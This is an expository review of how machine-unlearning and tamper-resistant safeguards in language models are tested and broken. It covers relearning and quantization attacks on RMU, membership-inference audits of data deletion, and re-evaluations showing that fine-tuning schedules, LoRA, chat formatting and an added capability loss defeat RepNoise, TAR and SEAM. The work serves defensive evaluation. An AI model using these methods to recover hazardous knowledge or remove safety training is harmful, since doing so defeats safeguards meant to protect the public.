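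A model that relearns a subject quickly probably retained some knowledge of it. However, Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows how quickly a model with no knowledge of the subject would learn it. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch without the material, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training one.

In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, training on five forget-set examples raised RMU's score by 32.5 points, or about 414 extra correct answers. Five abstracts can't contain 414 answers, so the model must have had most of them already. The ten retain-set examples are stronger evidence, because they come from text chosen not to overlap with the hazardous material. Fast recovery after training on the whole forget set would be much weaker evidence, since that training could teach the subject again.

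Many realistic attacks lie between these extremes. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), study benign relearning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmless, public text related to the forget set. The attacker needs either the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. In a simplified experiment, they found that when two keywords are closely linked in the data, relearning one makes it easier to recover the other. The attack is a serious threat to anyone relying on the safeguard, whether the recovered knowledge was still in the model or came from the new text. It is more ambiguous as a test of removal, because text more closely related to the target may teach the model more of it. Running the same fine-tuning on a control model that never knew the target would show how much the text itself teaches.

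Slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge was removed, because some safeguards, such as RepNoise, aim to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger attacked a model that RepNoise's developers supplied, trying many learning rates and training lengths. They eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Another test, quantization, requires no training. It stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Four bits allow 16 values, and eight bits allow 256. If unlearning moved a weight only slightly, coarse rounding can put it back on the value it would have had without unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that 4-bit versions of unlearned models tend to recover forgotten knowledge, while 8-bit versions behave much like the full model. Rounding adds no information, so whatever returns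 was already in the weights. Ordinary users also quantize models for convenience, without intending an attack.

Attackers don't always need attacks designed for a specific safeguard. Łucki and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zora Che and colleagues ran ready-made attacks on eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU. All eight were susceptible, though to different degrees.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, separates those that change the weights from those that intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or editing internal activations. The run-time methods preserve general ability well, but they don't remove the knowledge because they leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the intervention.

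### When nothing comes back

If relearning recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone, the attack may have been too weak, or the model may be too damaged to answer anything.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) gives an example of weak attacks on image classifiers. Relearning attacks borrowed from work on language models did little to restore the forgotten category. These attacks ignored how the network groups images of the same kind, so the researchers designed a new one around that grouping. They warn that the failure of the earlier attacks was not evidence of safety.

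An evaluator can guard against this by running the same attack on a model that certainly still has the knowledge but hides it, as Deeb and Roger did in their experiment with birthdays. Refusal training is an easy way to make another such model. If the attack recovers nothing even from a model like this, the experiment can't show whether the new method removed the knowledge or only hid it.

Damage to a model's other abilities is easier to detect, if the evaluator tests for it. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, ran plain gradient ascent on a small Llama model. It then scored 0% both on the facts it was meant to forget and on those it should have kept, and its answers lost every comparison with the original model's. A damaged model may still have the knowledge it was meant to lose. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%,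 and retraining still brought back much of what the model had seemed to forget.

### JensUn

Singh and colleagues built their own method, JensUn, to avoid this kind of damage. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to match the original model's output on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

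$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure with no upper limit. JSD has an upper limit, so the loss can't grow indefinitely as it does in gradient ascent. JSD also gives a smaller gradient at the start of training. If $q$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of "No idea", the size of the gradient is $2(1-q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler version and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JSD. At the start $q$ is close to zero, so the first is near its maximum of 2 and the second is near zero. In the experiments, large early steps did lasting harm to the model's general quality.

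Their test has 100 open questions about five lesser-known historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on 15 rewordings of the question, both with and without other solved questions before it. The original Llama-3.2-3B model scored 76% by this measure, and after unlearning with JensUn, it scored 0%. Accuracy on related facts that the model should keep fell from 60.1% to 56.0%.

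The relearning results depend on how long JensUn had run. After 200 unlearning steps, the setting used for those headline figures, fine-tuning on the retain set brought accuracy on the forgotten facts back to 23%. After 400 steps, the same attack brought it back to only 3%. Fine-tuning on unrelated general knowledge also reached 3%. That unrelated training raised accuracy from 2% to 51% in a model unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent, so it can uncover hidden facts.

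It was less effective against RMU, which rose only from 12% to 14%. Łucki and colleagues had restored nearly all of RMU's multiple-choice score with ten retain-set examples. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, facts and training differ. One possible reason for the difference is that open questions require fluent answers, and RMU can suppress fluency even when the model would still score the right option highest. If so, this test understates how much knowledge RMU leaves behind. This is less of a concern for JensUn, whose general answers stayed about as good as the original model's.

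Singh and colleagues also ran a harder attack that resembles Deeb and Roger's. They retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two of the five events and tested it on the questions from the other three. It recovered 5% of those answers after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, which is about nine of 60 if the questions are split evenly among the events. In a separate test, they retrained on up to 10 of the 20 Salem questions and recovered at most one of the others. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits didn't bring the facts back.

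This is much better than RMU's record, but some of the facts behind the 15% were probably still in the weights, because the answers are names, dates and places, which a model rarely guesses correctly. The score was also higher at 1,000 steps than at 200, and an attacker could keep going. The main paper gives results from these harder tests only for JensUn, so a reader can't see how much the same attack would recover from a method known to hide knowledge. It is also unclear how well the unlearning scales. When the group doubled the number of famous people to forget from 10 to 20 on another benchmark, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

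### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest why relearning is usually so easy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's representations vary most from one text to another. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly moved representations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor components survived relearning much better.

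Their theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses along component $k$ as roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. The derivation treats the network as if it responded linearly to small changes in its weights, which is only an approximation.

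Their proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's retraining attack on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. On its own, MCU made little difference. Retraining brought the model unlearned with RMU back to 54.6%, and the model unlearned with both RMU and MCU back to 53.9%.

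Combining methods produced the large gains. With MLP Breaking alone, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, retraining brought the score back to 55.8%. Adding CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates, cut that to 37.2%, and adding MCU as well cut it to 31.6%, a recovered share of 18%. CIR therefore accounted for most of the reduction, although its results fit the same explanation. When the group removed middle-ranking or random components instead of the dominant ones, retraining recovered more, about 37%, which supports their account of the cause.

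These differences rest on few questions. The cybersecurity set has 203, and a fifth of them form the held-out test, so the gap between 37.2% and 31.6% is about two questions. The paper's full results also include a combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and an existing technique for smoother training. Its accuracy recovered to only 28.5%, lower than the version with MCU. The evidence for the general explanation looks stronger than the evidence for this method.

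Xiao and colleagues also attacked MCU adaptively. Their attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on part of the forget set, which targets what MCU changes. Gradient ascent collapsed under this attack, MLP Breaking with CIR weakened somewhat, and the version with MCU weakened least. They leave attacks through prompts and quantization to future work.

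### Which claims outsiders have tested

RMU has had the most outside scrutiny, and it failed. Besides the white-box results, Deeb and Roger cite a 2024 experiment in which hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) extracted harmful information from an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks. This matters for a company that keeps its weights private, because RMU's makers had claimed it protected against attackers without access to the weights. Outside attackers have also tested NPO, and they recovered about half to two-thirds of the knowledge with a few examples and all of it with 1,000.

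Xiao and colleagues, who did not design CIR, tested it against an adaptive attack alongside their own method. They had a rival technique to promote, but their best combinations included CIR, so they had little reason to make it look bad. The attack weakened the combination of CIR and MLP Breaking, but it still held up much better than gradient ascent.

The results above for JensUn and MCU come from their own designers. Both groups tested more thoroughly than RMU's designers did in 2024, and MCU's designers wrote an attack specifically against it. Both claims are still at the second of the four stages that image defenses went through, where the designers have presented evidence but an outsider's adaptive attack has yet to be considered. An obvious attack to try on JensUn is orthogonalization, which recovered the most from RMU. JensUn trains a model towards one fixed phrase, and if a single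 direction in the model's representations produces that refusal, removing the direction would show whether the model still holds the facts.

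## Auditing data deletion with membership inference

Unlearning hazardous knowledge targets a whole subject, but a developer may also have to remove one person's records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Deleting a file from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it, and *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the regulation does not define how to test a trained model for what remains of the data.

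### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the developer a model that training without the record could just as well have produced. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on everything else. A scheme by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues needs less computation. It splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of the models. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that each model then learns from less data, and that requests scattered across many groups can take as much computation as full retraining.

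Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead, as RMU and NPO do. Only a few approximate methods have a mathematical guarantee. For the rest, developers need evidence that the adjusted model behaves like a retrained one, and they usually get it from membership inference.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. In a deletion audit, it has to choose between two hypotheses:

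- $H_1$: the model trained on the record and then unlearned it.
- $H_0$: the model never trained on the record.

Hayes and colleagues describe the audit as a game. A referee flips a coin and hands the attacker either a record that the model has unlearned or one that it never saw. The attacker can query the model and knows how the developer trained it and ran the unlearning. If unlearning were perfect, no attacker could correctly guess which kind of record it was more than half the time. An attacker who reliably does better has shown that the unlearning left a trace, but one who doesn't may just have a poor method.

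The weak form of the audit applies one threshold to all records. The auditor measures the model's loss on deleted and unseen records, picks the threshold that best separates the two groups, and flags every record below it. But some records are much harder to learn than others. Suppose a clear photograph of a truck has a loss of about 0.05 whether or not the model trained on it, while a mislabelled photograph has a loss of 2 after unlearning and 5 if the model never saw it. A loss of 2 is then strong evidence that the model trained on the mislabelled photograph, but a threshold suited to ordinary photographs would count it as unseen.

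The strong form runs a separate test for each record. Hayes and colleagues call theirs U-LiRA, after an earlier likelihood ratio attack called LiRA. For one record, it works as follows:

1. Train many reference models (usually called shadow models) on random datasets that include the record, and run the unlearning method on each to remove it.
2. Train as many reference models without the record.
3. Take each model's probability $p$ for the correct answer, rescale it as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a bell curve to each of the two groups.
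4. Compute the same quantity, $o$, for the model under audit, and see which curve makes it more likely:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

The top curve comes from the models that unlearned the record and the bottom curve from those never trained on it. If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the auditor guesses that the model was once trained on the record. With a higher cut-off, the auditor raises fewer false alarms but misses more deleted records.

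### The gap between weak and strong audits

An auditor can use one reference model for many records at once, but still needs many reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran unlearning on each classifier 40 times, with a different forget set of 200 images each time, producing 10,240 unlearned models. They used half as reference models and half as targets. Every image had 128 reference models for each hypothesis.

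Before any unlearning, the weak and strong audits were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with either of the two best methods, the weak audit's accuracy fell below 55%, which by itself would suggest that unlearning had almost completely worked, but the strong audit's margin over random guessing was two to three times as large. The two audits ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a weak audit may be good enough for choosing between methods.

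The group also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 300 extra ones, which contained random strings, invented private details, or false and hostile answers. They then tried to unlearn one kind of extra pair at a time. With one unlearning method, which just continued training on the other data, the strong audit stayed at about 80% accuracy or higher on everything except the random strings. Those were nearly forgotten after two passes of unlearning. Further passes raised the model's loss on them so far above normal that the audit could recognize them again, because an unusually high loss reveals a deleted record just as an unusually low one does.

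Hayes and colleagues then tried to design an unlearning method that would beat their own audit. The method stopped unlearning a string once the model's loss on it exceeded the average loss of models not trained on that string. The audit was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept raising the loss on those the method had already finished unlearning.

U-LiRA can also understate how much influence the deleted data still has on the model. It assumes that the distributions it compares are normal, but unlearning can change their shape. For one CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA's accuracy was 50.1%, about chance, but fitting a more flexible curve raised it to 55.6%.

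### Why averages hide the exposed records

Accuracy over a whole forget set is an average, so it can look good even when some people's records are exposed. Two rates describe the audit better. The true positive rate is the share of deleted records that the audit correctly flags as training data, and the false positive rate is the share of never-seen records that it flags by mistake. The two rates are equal if the audit is only guessing.

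Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 records. Ten remain fully exposed, so the audit always flags them, and the other 990 look exactly like records the model never saw. If $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{10 + 990f}{1000}$$

When $f$ is 50%, the audit flags 50.5% of the deleted records, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When $f$ is 0.1%, it flags about 1.1%, eleven times the rate expected by chance. The model is the same in both cases, but the ten exposed records are noticeable only at the stricter threshold.

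Low false positive rates also matter because deleted records are usually rare. Gulati and Wunder tested detectors for telling deleted records from those the developer kept. The best two ranked the records almost perfectly. But with one deleted record for every 100 kept, the researchers projected that only 37% to 79% of the flagged records would have been deleted.

Even a strict threshold can fail if the forget set is large enough. With the same ten exposed records among 100,000, the audit at $f$ = 0.1% flags 0.11% of the records, barely above chance. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make this point with an absurd defense called "name and shame". It reveals whether one person was in the training data and protects everyone else completely. Over a dataset $D$, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at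 most $1/|D|$, so adding more people makes the defense look better even though that one person still has no privacy.

Real training examples also differ in how exposed they are to membership inference. Aerni and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, with no unlearning involved. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of the training images overall, but its true positive rate on the most exposed image, measured over 20,000 models, was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mostly mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

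Few people can train 20,000 models, so the group proposed testing on canaries, which are records built to resemble the most exposed ones. Using 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries, the group closely matched the worst-case result with only 64 models. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead gave only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Canaries also have to suit the defense, since mislabelled images reveal little about a method that ignores labels for most of its training. The group tested five privacy defenses with canaries and adaptive attacks, and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

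### Choosing which records to test

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the same lesson to deletion in an audit called RULI. They first looked for images that ordinary models memorize strongly, then deleted these together with well-protected images and measured the result only on the memorized ones.

RULI also changes which models are compared. U-LiRA's published algorithm compares models that unlearned the record with models retrained without it. RULI replaces the retrained models with models that unlearned other records and never saw this one, because the model under audit has gone through unlearning whether or not it was trained on this record. A second test measures how easily an auditor can tell unlearning from retraining.

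The table shows how much each change contributes, measured by the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The results are for SCRUB, one of the two best methods in Hayes and colleagues' tests, and are averaged over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

| Deleted records tested | U-LiRA's comparison | RULI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one category | 1.13% | 1.7% |
| Strongly memorized images | 8.6% | 11.8% |

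Guessing would give 1%, so an auditor who tested random images would have found almost nothing with either comparison. The choice of images affected the result much more than the choice of comparison.

One method, which removes many of the network's weights and then fine-tunes it on the retain set, did well on privacy, leaving RULI with a true positive rate of 1.4% on the memorized images. But it did not reproduce retraining, since the second test distinguished unlearning from retraining 23.3% of the time at the same false positive rate. In a related experiment, the unlearned model correctly classified only 45% of the memorized images that the developer meant to keep, compared with 96% for a retrained model.

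Naderloui and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models on Wikipedia text and had them unlearn sequences of seven tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences.

### Deletion can expose the records that remain

Most evaluations of unlearning ignore the retain set. Hayes and colleagues ran their strong audit on it before and after unlearning, and found that the two best methods made more than half of the kept images easier to identify. Another method did so for nearly 70%. This is probably because many of these methods keep training on the retain set, so the model memorizes it further.

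Exact unlearning avoids this extra training but can still expose other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) scored every CIFAR-10 image by how easily an attacker could identify it as training data, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and retrained from scratch. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of the training images. Leaving the 5,000 out of the count lowered this to 0.1%, so they expected about the same rate after retraining without them. The measured rate was 0.6%, because images that had been safe were now exposed.

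Carlini and colleagues ruled out measurement noise, the smaller dataset and duplicate images as explanations. The effect seems to be local. An unusual image becomes more conspicuous when a few others like it are removed from the training data. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. An attacker could exploit this by requesting the deletion of records that make someone else's record less conspicuous.

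An audit result therefore holds only for the exact dataset the model was trained on, so a record that passes one audit may fail another after more records are deleted.

### The cost of a strong audit

A strong audit can take more computation than the retraining it is meant to avoid. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that auditing 1,200 target records with U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one reference model, and that RULI takes about 36 times as much. A developer with a small model and a single deletion request would do better to retrain the model and release the result.

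The audit makes more sense as a one-time test of an unlearning method that the developer will then use for many deletion requests. But this assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and the onion effect is a reason to doubt that.

For large language models, even one full retraining is usually too expensive, so researchers audit only the fine-tuning data. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned every reference model from the same pre-trained PaLM 2. They report a total of 2,400 models, but that figure multiplies the 20 models trained without the extra data by the 20 trained with it. Adding up the models they describe gives about 160, still a lot of fine-tuning for 300 short texts. Naderloui and colleagues accept that testing record by record may be impractical for commercial language models. Almost no one can run a strong audit for a record in such a model's original training data.

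### Cheaper audits

Gulati and Wunder use a few exact retrainings to check the audit itself. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random deleted record above a random comparison record, where 0.5 is chance. Exact retraining leaves out the deleted records, so a sound test should score a retrained model at about 0.5. On a benchmark of scientific abstracts, the score was 0.47. On one of books, it was 0.12 for one language model and 0.26 for the other, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. The comparison books came from a different population. When the researchers switched to unused books from the same source, the score of 0.26 rose to 0.52.

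They then tested three approximate methods on the abstracts, using a model with about a billion parameters. To pass, a method had to bring the AUC close to 0.5, move the loss on deleted records at least half as far as retraining did, and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. No setting of any method passed. Four of the seven gradient-ascent settings did bring the AUC close to 0.5, but only by wrecking the model.

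Failing this audit is informative, but passing it would provide little information about individuals. In the example with ten exposed records out of 1,000, the AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, well inside the accepted range of 0.45 to 0.55.

*SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference models. It compares the model's internal features for deleted records with its features for kept and unseen ones, and estimates what share of the deleted records look unseen. This takes little compute, but the result is an average over the deleted group. In the same example, a perfect estimate would be 99%.

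A third approach tests mathematical guarantees. Certified unlearning promises that for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference model} \in S]$$

and the same with the two sides swapped, where the developer makes the reference model without the deleted data. (Many versions also allow a small extra term.) The true positive rate of any test that compares the two can then be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, that is 0.27%, and the limit covers the most exposed record as well as the average one.

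Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. They train on a random half of some candidate batches of data, unlearn that half, and try to guess from the final model which batches were in it. The more they guess correctly, the higher the bound. On an image classifier, two certified methods had bounds near zero for strict guarantees, while simple fine-tuning on the retain set had a bound of 81.5, which amounts to no protection. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method whose proof assumes a convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks do not have.

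A low bound is weaker evidence. Gradient ascent carries no guarantee, yet its bound was only 0.17 on a small text model. One certified method's bound stayed near zero even when its settings allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, so the audit may not be sensitive enough to find leakage there. The audit also needs dozens of complete training runs, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues have tried it only on small models.

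Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, study what evidence of deletion a company could give the person who requested it. The company compares the probabilities that its models from before and after the deletion give to the same text. If these differ much more on deleted data than on kept data, it can present that gap as evidence. None of eleven unlearning methods provided this evidence while also making the model forget the data, hiding the deletion from outsiders and keeping the model useful.

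The gap shows only that the model's behavior on the deleted data changed, not that it now matches a model that never saw the data. Tiwary and colleagues weaken this evidence further by training the model directly to widen the gap where it is too small. Their system then uses the original model to draft every answer and rejects drafts on which the two models disagree too much. The company therefore keeps using a model trained on the data it agreed to delete.

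## Testing whether a safeguard survives changes to the weights

A few steps of fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge or undo ordinary refusal training. Several groups have therefore tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive changes to a model's weights or internal states. Two early attempts, RepNoise and TAR, appeared in 2024, and Qi and colleagues published the first detailed re-evaluation of them later that year.

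### How RepNoise works

Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so it works fastest when the model's representations already contain something useful for the new task. RepNoise tries to take that starting material away. In the notation of Zloczower and colleagues, its training loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h + \alpha\,R_{\text{noise}}$$

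The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, keeps the model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. Subtracting the harmful-behaviour loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ makes harmful answers less likely. $R_{\text{noise}}$ measures the distance between the model's representations of harmful text and random noise, so lowering it makes the two hard to tell apart. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much each term counts.

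In the original tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### How TAR works

TAR applies the idea behind adversarial training to fine-tuning attacks. Its designers first install an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which maps representations of hazardous text to random vectors. They then repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning attack on the current model, measure how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the weights from before the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

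$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack drawn from the training set of attacks $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's predictions and representations on other text close to what they were.

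The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. Maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its prediction evenly over every possible next token, kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. The group had first tried the obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's own loss, but the model learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly.

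Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, and the full procedure repeats this 750 times. Calculating exactly how the weights after 64 steps depend on the starting weights would take a great deal of computation. TAR skips that calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and applies the gradient found at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

In the revised version of the paper, TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%. Averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, the score rose to 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also reduced general knowledge, measured on MMLU without the related subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

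Mądry's formula for image classifiers takes the maximum over every permitted change, while TAR averages over attacks its designers picked. They had to pick because nobody can search all possible fine-tuning runs for the worst one, but an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows how much the selection matters. An attack that fine-tunes first on harmless text and then on hazardous text had broken earlier versions of TAR. When they left this attack out of training, it raised the biology score to 58.7%. When they included a 64-step version, attacks of the same kind lasting 500 steps reached only 29.7%. TAR can therefore learn to resist much longer versions of an attack used in training, but the 58.7% score suggests that attacks its designers did not think of could still succeed.

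### Running the same attacks again

The original RepNoise code fed the fine-tuning examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on random shuffling and ran each attack five times. At two of the three original learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without RepNoise became under the same attack.

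Qi and colleagues did the same with three attacks from the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these recovered nothing and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the original numbers were not wrong. But for each attack, the best of five runs raised the score from about 25% to more than 60%.

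An attack that usually fails can still be likely to succeed at least once in five runs. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is $1-(1-p)^5$. With $p = 0.3$, that is 83%. An evaluator who ran the attack only once would have a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the effect and found a bug that helps explain it. Standard software had overridden the random seeds they set, so the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed this, TAR still resisted attacks consistently for about 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. They reran their main tests with attacks of 500 steps by default, and changed their abstract to claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

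The attacks also succeeded more consistently against both safeguards when Qi and colleagues replaced each group's custom training code with a widely used public trainer and kept the other main settings the same. Against RepNoise, the attacks left the model as vulnerable as one without the defense.

### Unstable gradients in TAR

TAR did make some attacks less reliable. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of its gradient at every step. During the first few steps, the gradient became extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model too badly for the rest of the attack to repair.

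If so, an attacker only needs to start more gently. Fine-tuning often begins with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly to its full value. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup in one of the original attacks from 30 steps to 100, then let the rate decline gradually. At the tenth step, the learning rate was now a tenth of its full value instead of a third. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack succeeded consistently. The same schedule also recovered most of the biology score when they fine-tuned on the retain set, which is text that TAR was not supposed to suppress.

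This closely resembles the exploding gradients of 2018, in which a defense made the attacker's search unstable without removing what the attacker was looking for. It also resembles the problem that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by switching to entropy.

Switching to LoRA was an even simpler way to defeat TAR. TAR's designers had reported that a LoRA attack largely succeeded, while an otherwise identical attack without LoRA recovered only part of the score. In the revised version of their paper, they describe TAR's resistance to such methods as varying and suggest training against more kinds of attack.

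### Prompt format and lost abilities

An attacker could get around the safeguard in the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released without fine-tuning it. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question, and Qi and colleagues put the same question in Llama-3's usual chat format. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so instead of relying only on the probabilities of the four letters, they had people and GPT-4o identify which option it chose. It scored above 45% on biology, compared with about 25% in the standard format.

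Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their retain set, which contained a lot of text about the biology they were trying to suppress. They removed that text and released a second model without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Qi and colleagues compared both releases with the original model on a wider range of tests. Perplexity, in the last row, measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so higher values suggest less fluent answers.

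| Test | Original model | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity on harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

TAR's main results for hazardous knowledge used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to measure general ability. A model can choose the right letter even if it can no longer write out a solution, which probably explains why a loss of about ten points on MMLU coincided with near-total failure at school maths. Both releases also answered more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did, so TAR's training seems to have weakened the existing refusals.

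### Fifteen defenses and two strategies

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses in 2026, including RepNoise and TAR, and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to keep an attacker from making progress on harmful behaviour. The other three, including CTRAP, use self-destruction, which sacrifices the model's usefulness instead.

The training losses fall into four templates. Each adds something to the same alignment loss, and two of the defenses combine two templates.

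| Template | What training does | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Keeps the model aligned when something slightly disturbs its weights or representations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, Antibody |
| Information removal | Strips useful structure from representations of harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and penalizes an unwanted result | TAR, MLAC, Booster, AntiDote, CTRAP, Antibody, KT-IPA |
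| Coupling | Ties progress on harmful text to damage on other tasks | SEAM, SDD |

All four assume an attacker who trains only to lower $\mathcal{L}_h$, so none accounts for the combined loss $\mathcal{L}_h + \lambda\mathcal{L}_c$. An attacker can easily add the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$, which only requires ordinary examples of good answers. Defenders can't make this signal useless, because they need it to keep the released model useful.

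A small calculation shows why the extra term works against self-destruction. SEAM's training tries to point the gradients of $\mathcal{L}_h$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ in opposite directions, so that a step towards harmful behaviour is also a step away from usefulness. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. For a small step of size $\eta$ and with $\lambda = 1$, the losses change by approximately

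$$\begin{aligned}
\text{harm only:}\quad & \Delta\mathcal{L}_h = -\eta, & \Delta\mathcal{L}_c &= -\eta c\\
\text{harm and capability:}\quad & \Delta\mathcal{L}_h = -\eta(1+c), & \Delta\mathcal{L}_c &= -\eta(1+c)
\end{aligned}$$

If $c = -0.8$, the harm-only attacker gains $\eta$ in harmfulness and loses $0.8\eta$ in capability. The other attacker improves both by $0.2\eta$. Harmfulness increases five times more slowly, but the trap no longer works. Only perfectly opposed gradients would stop the attack, and they would have to stay opposed as the weights changed.

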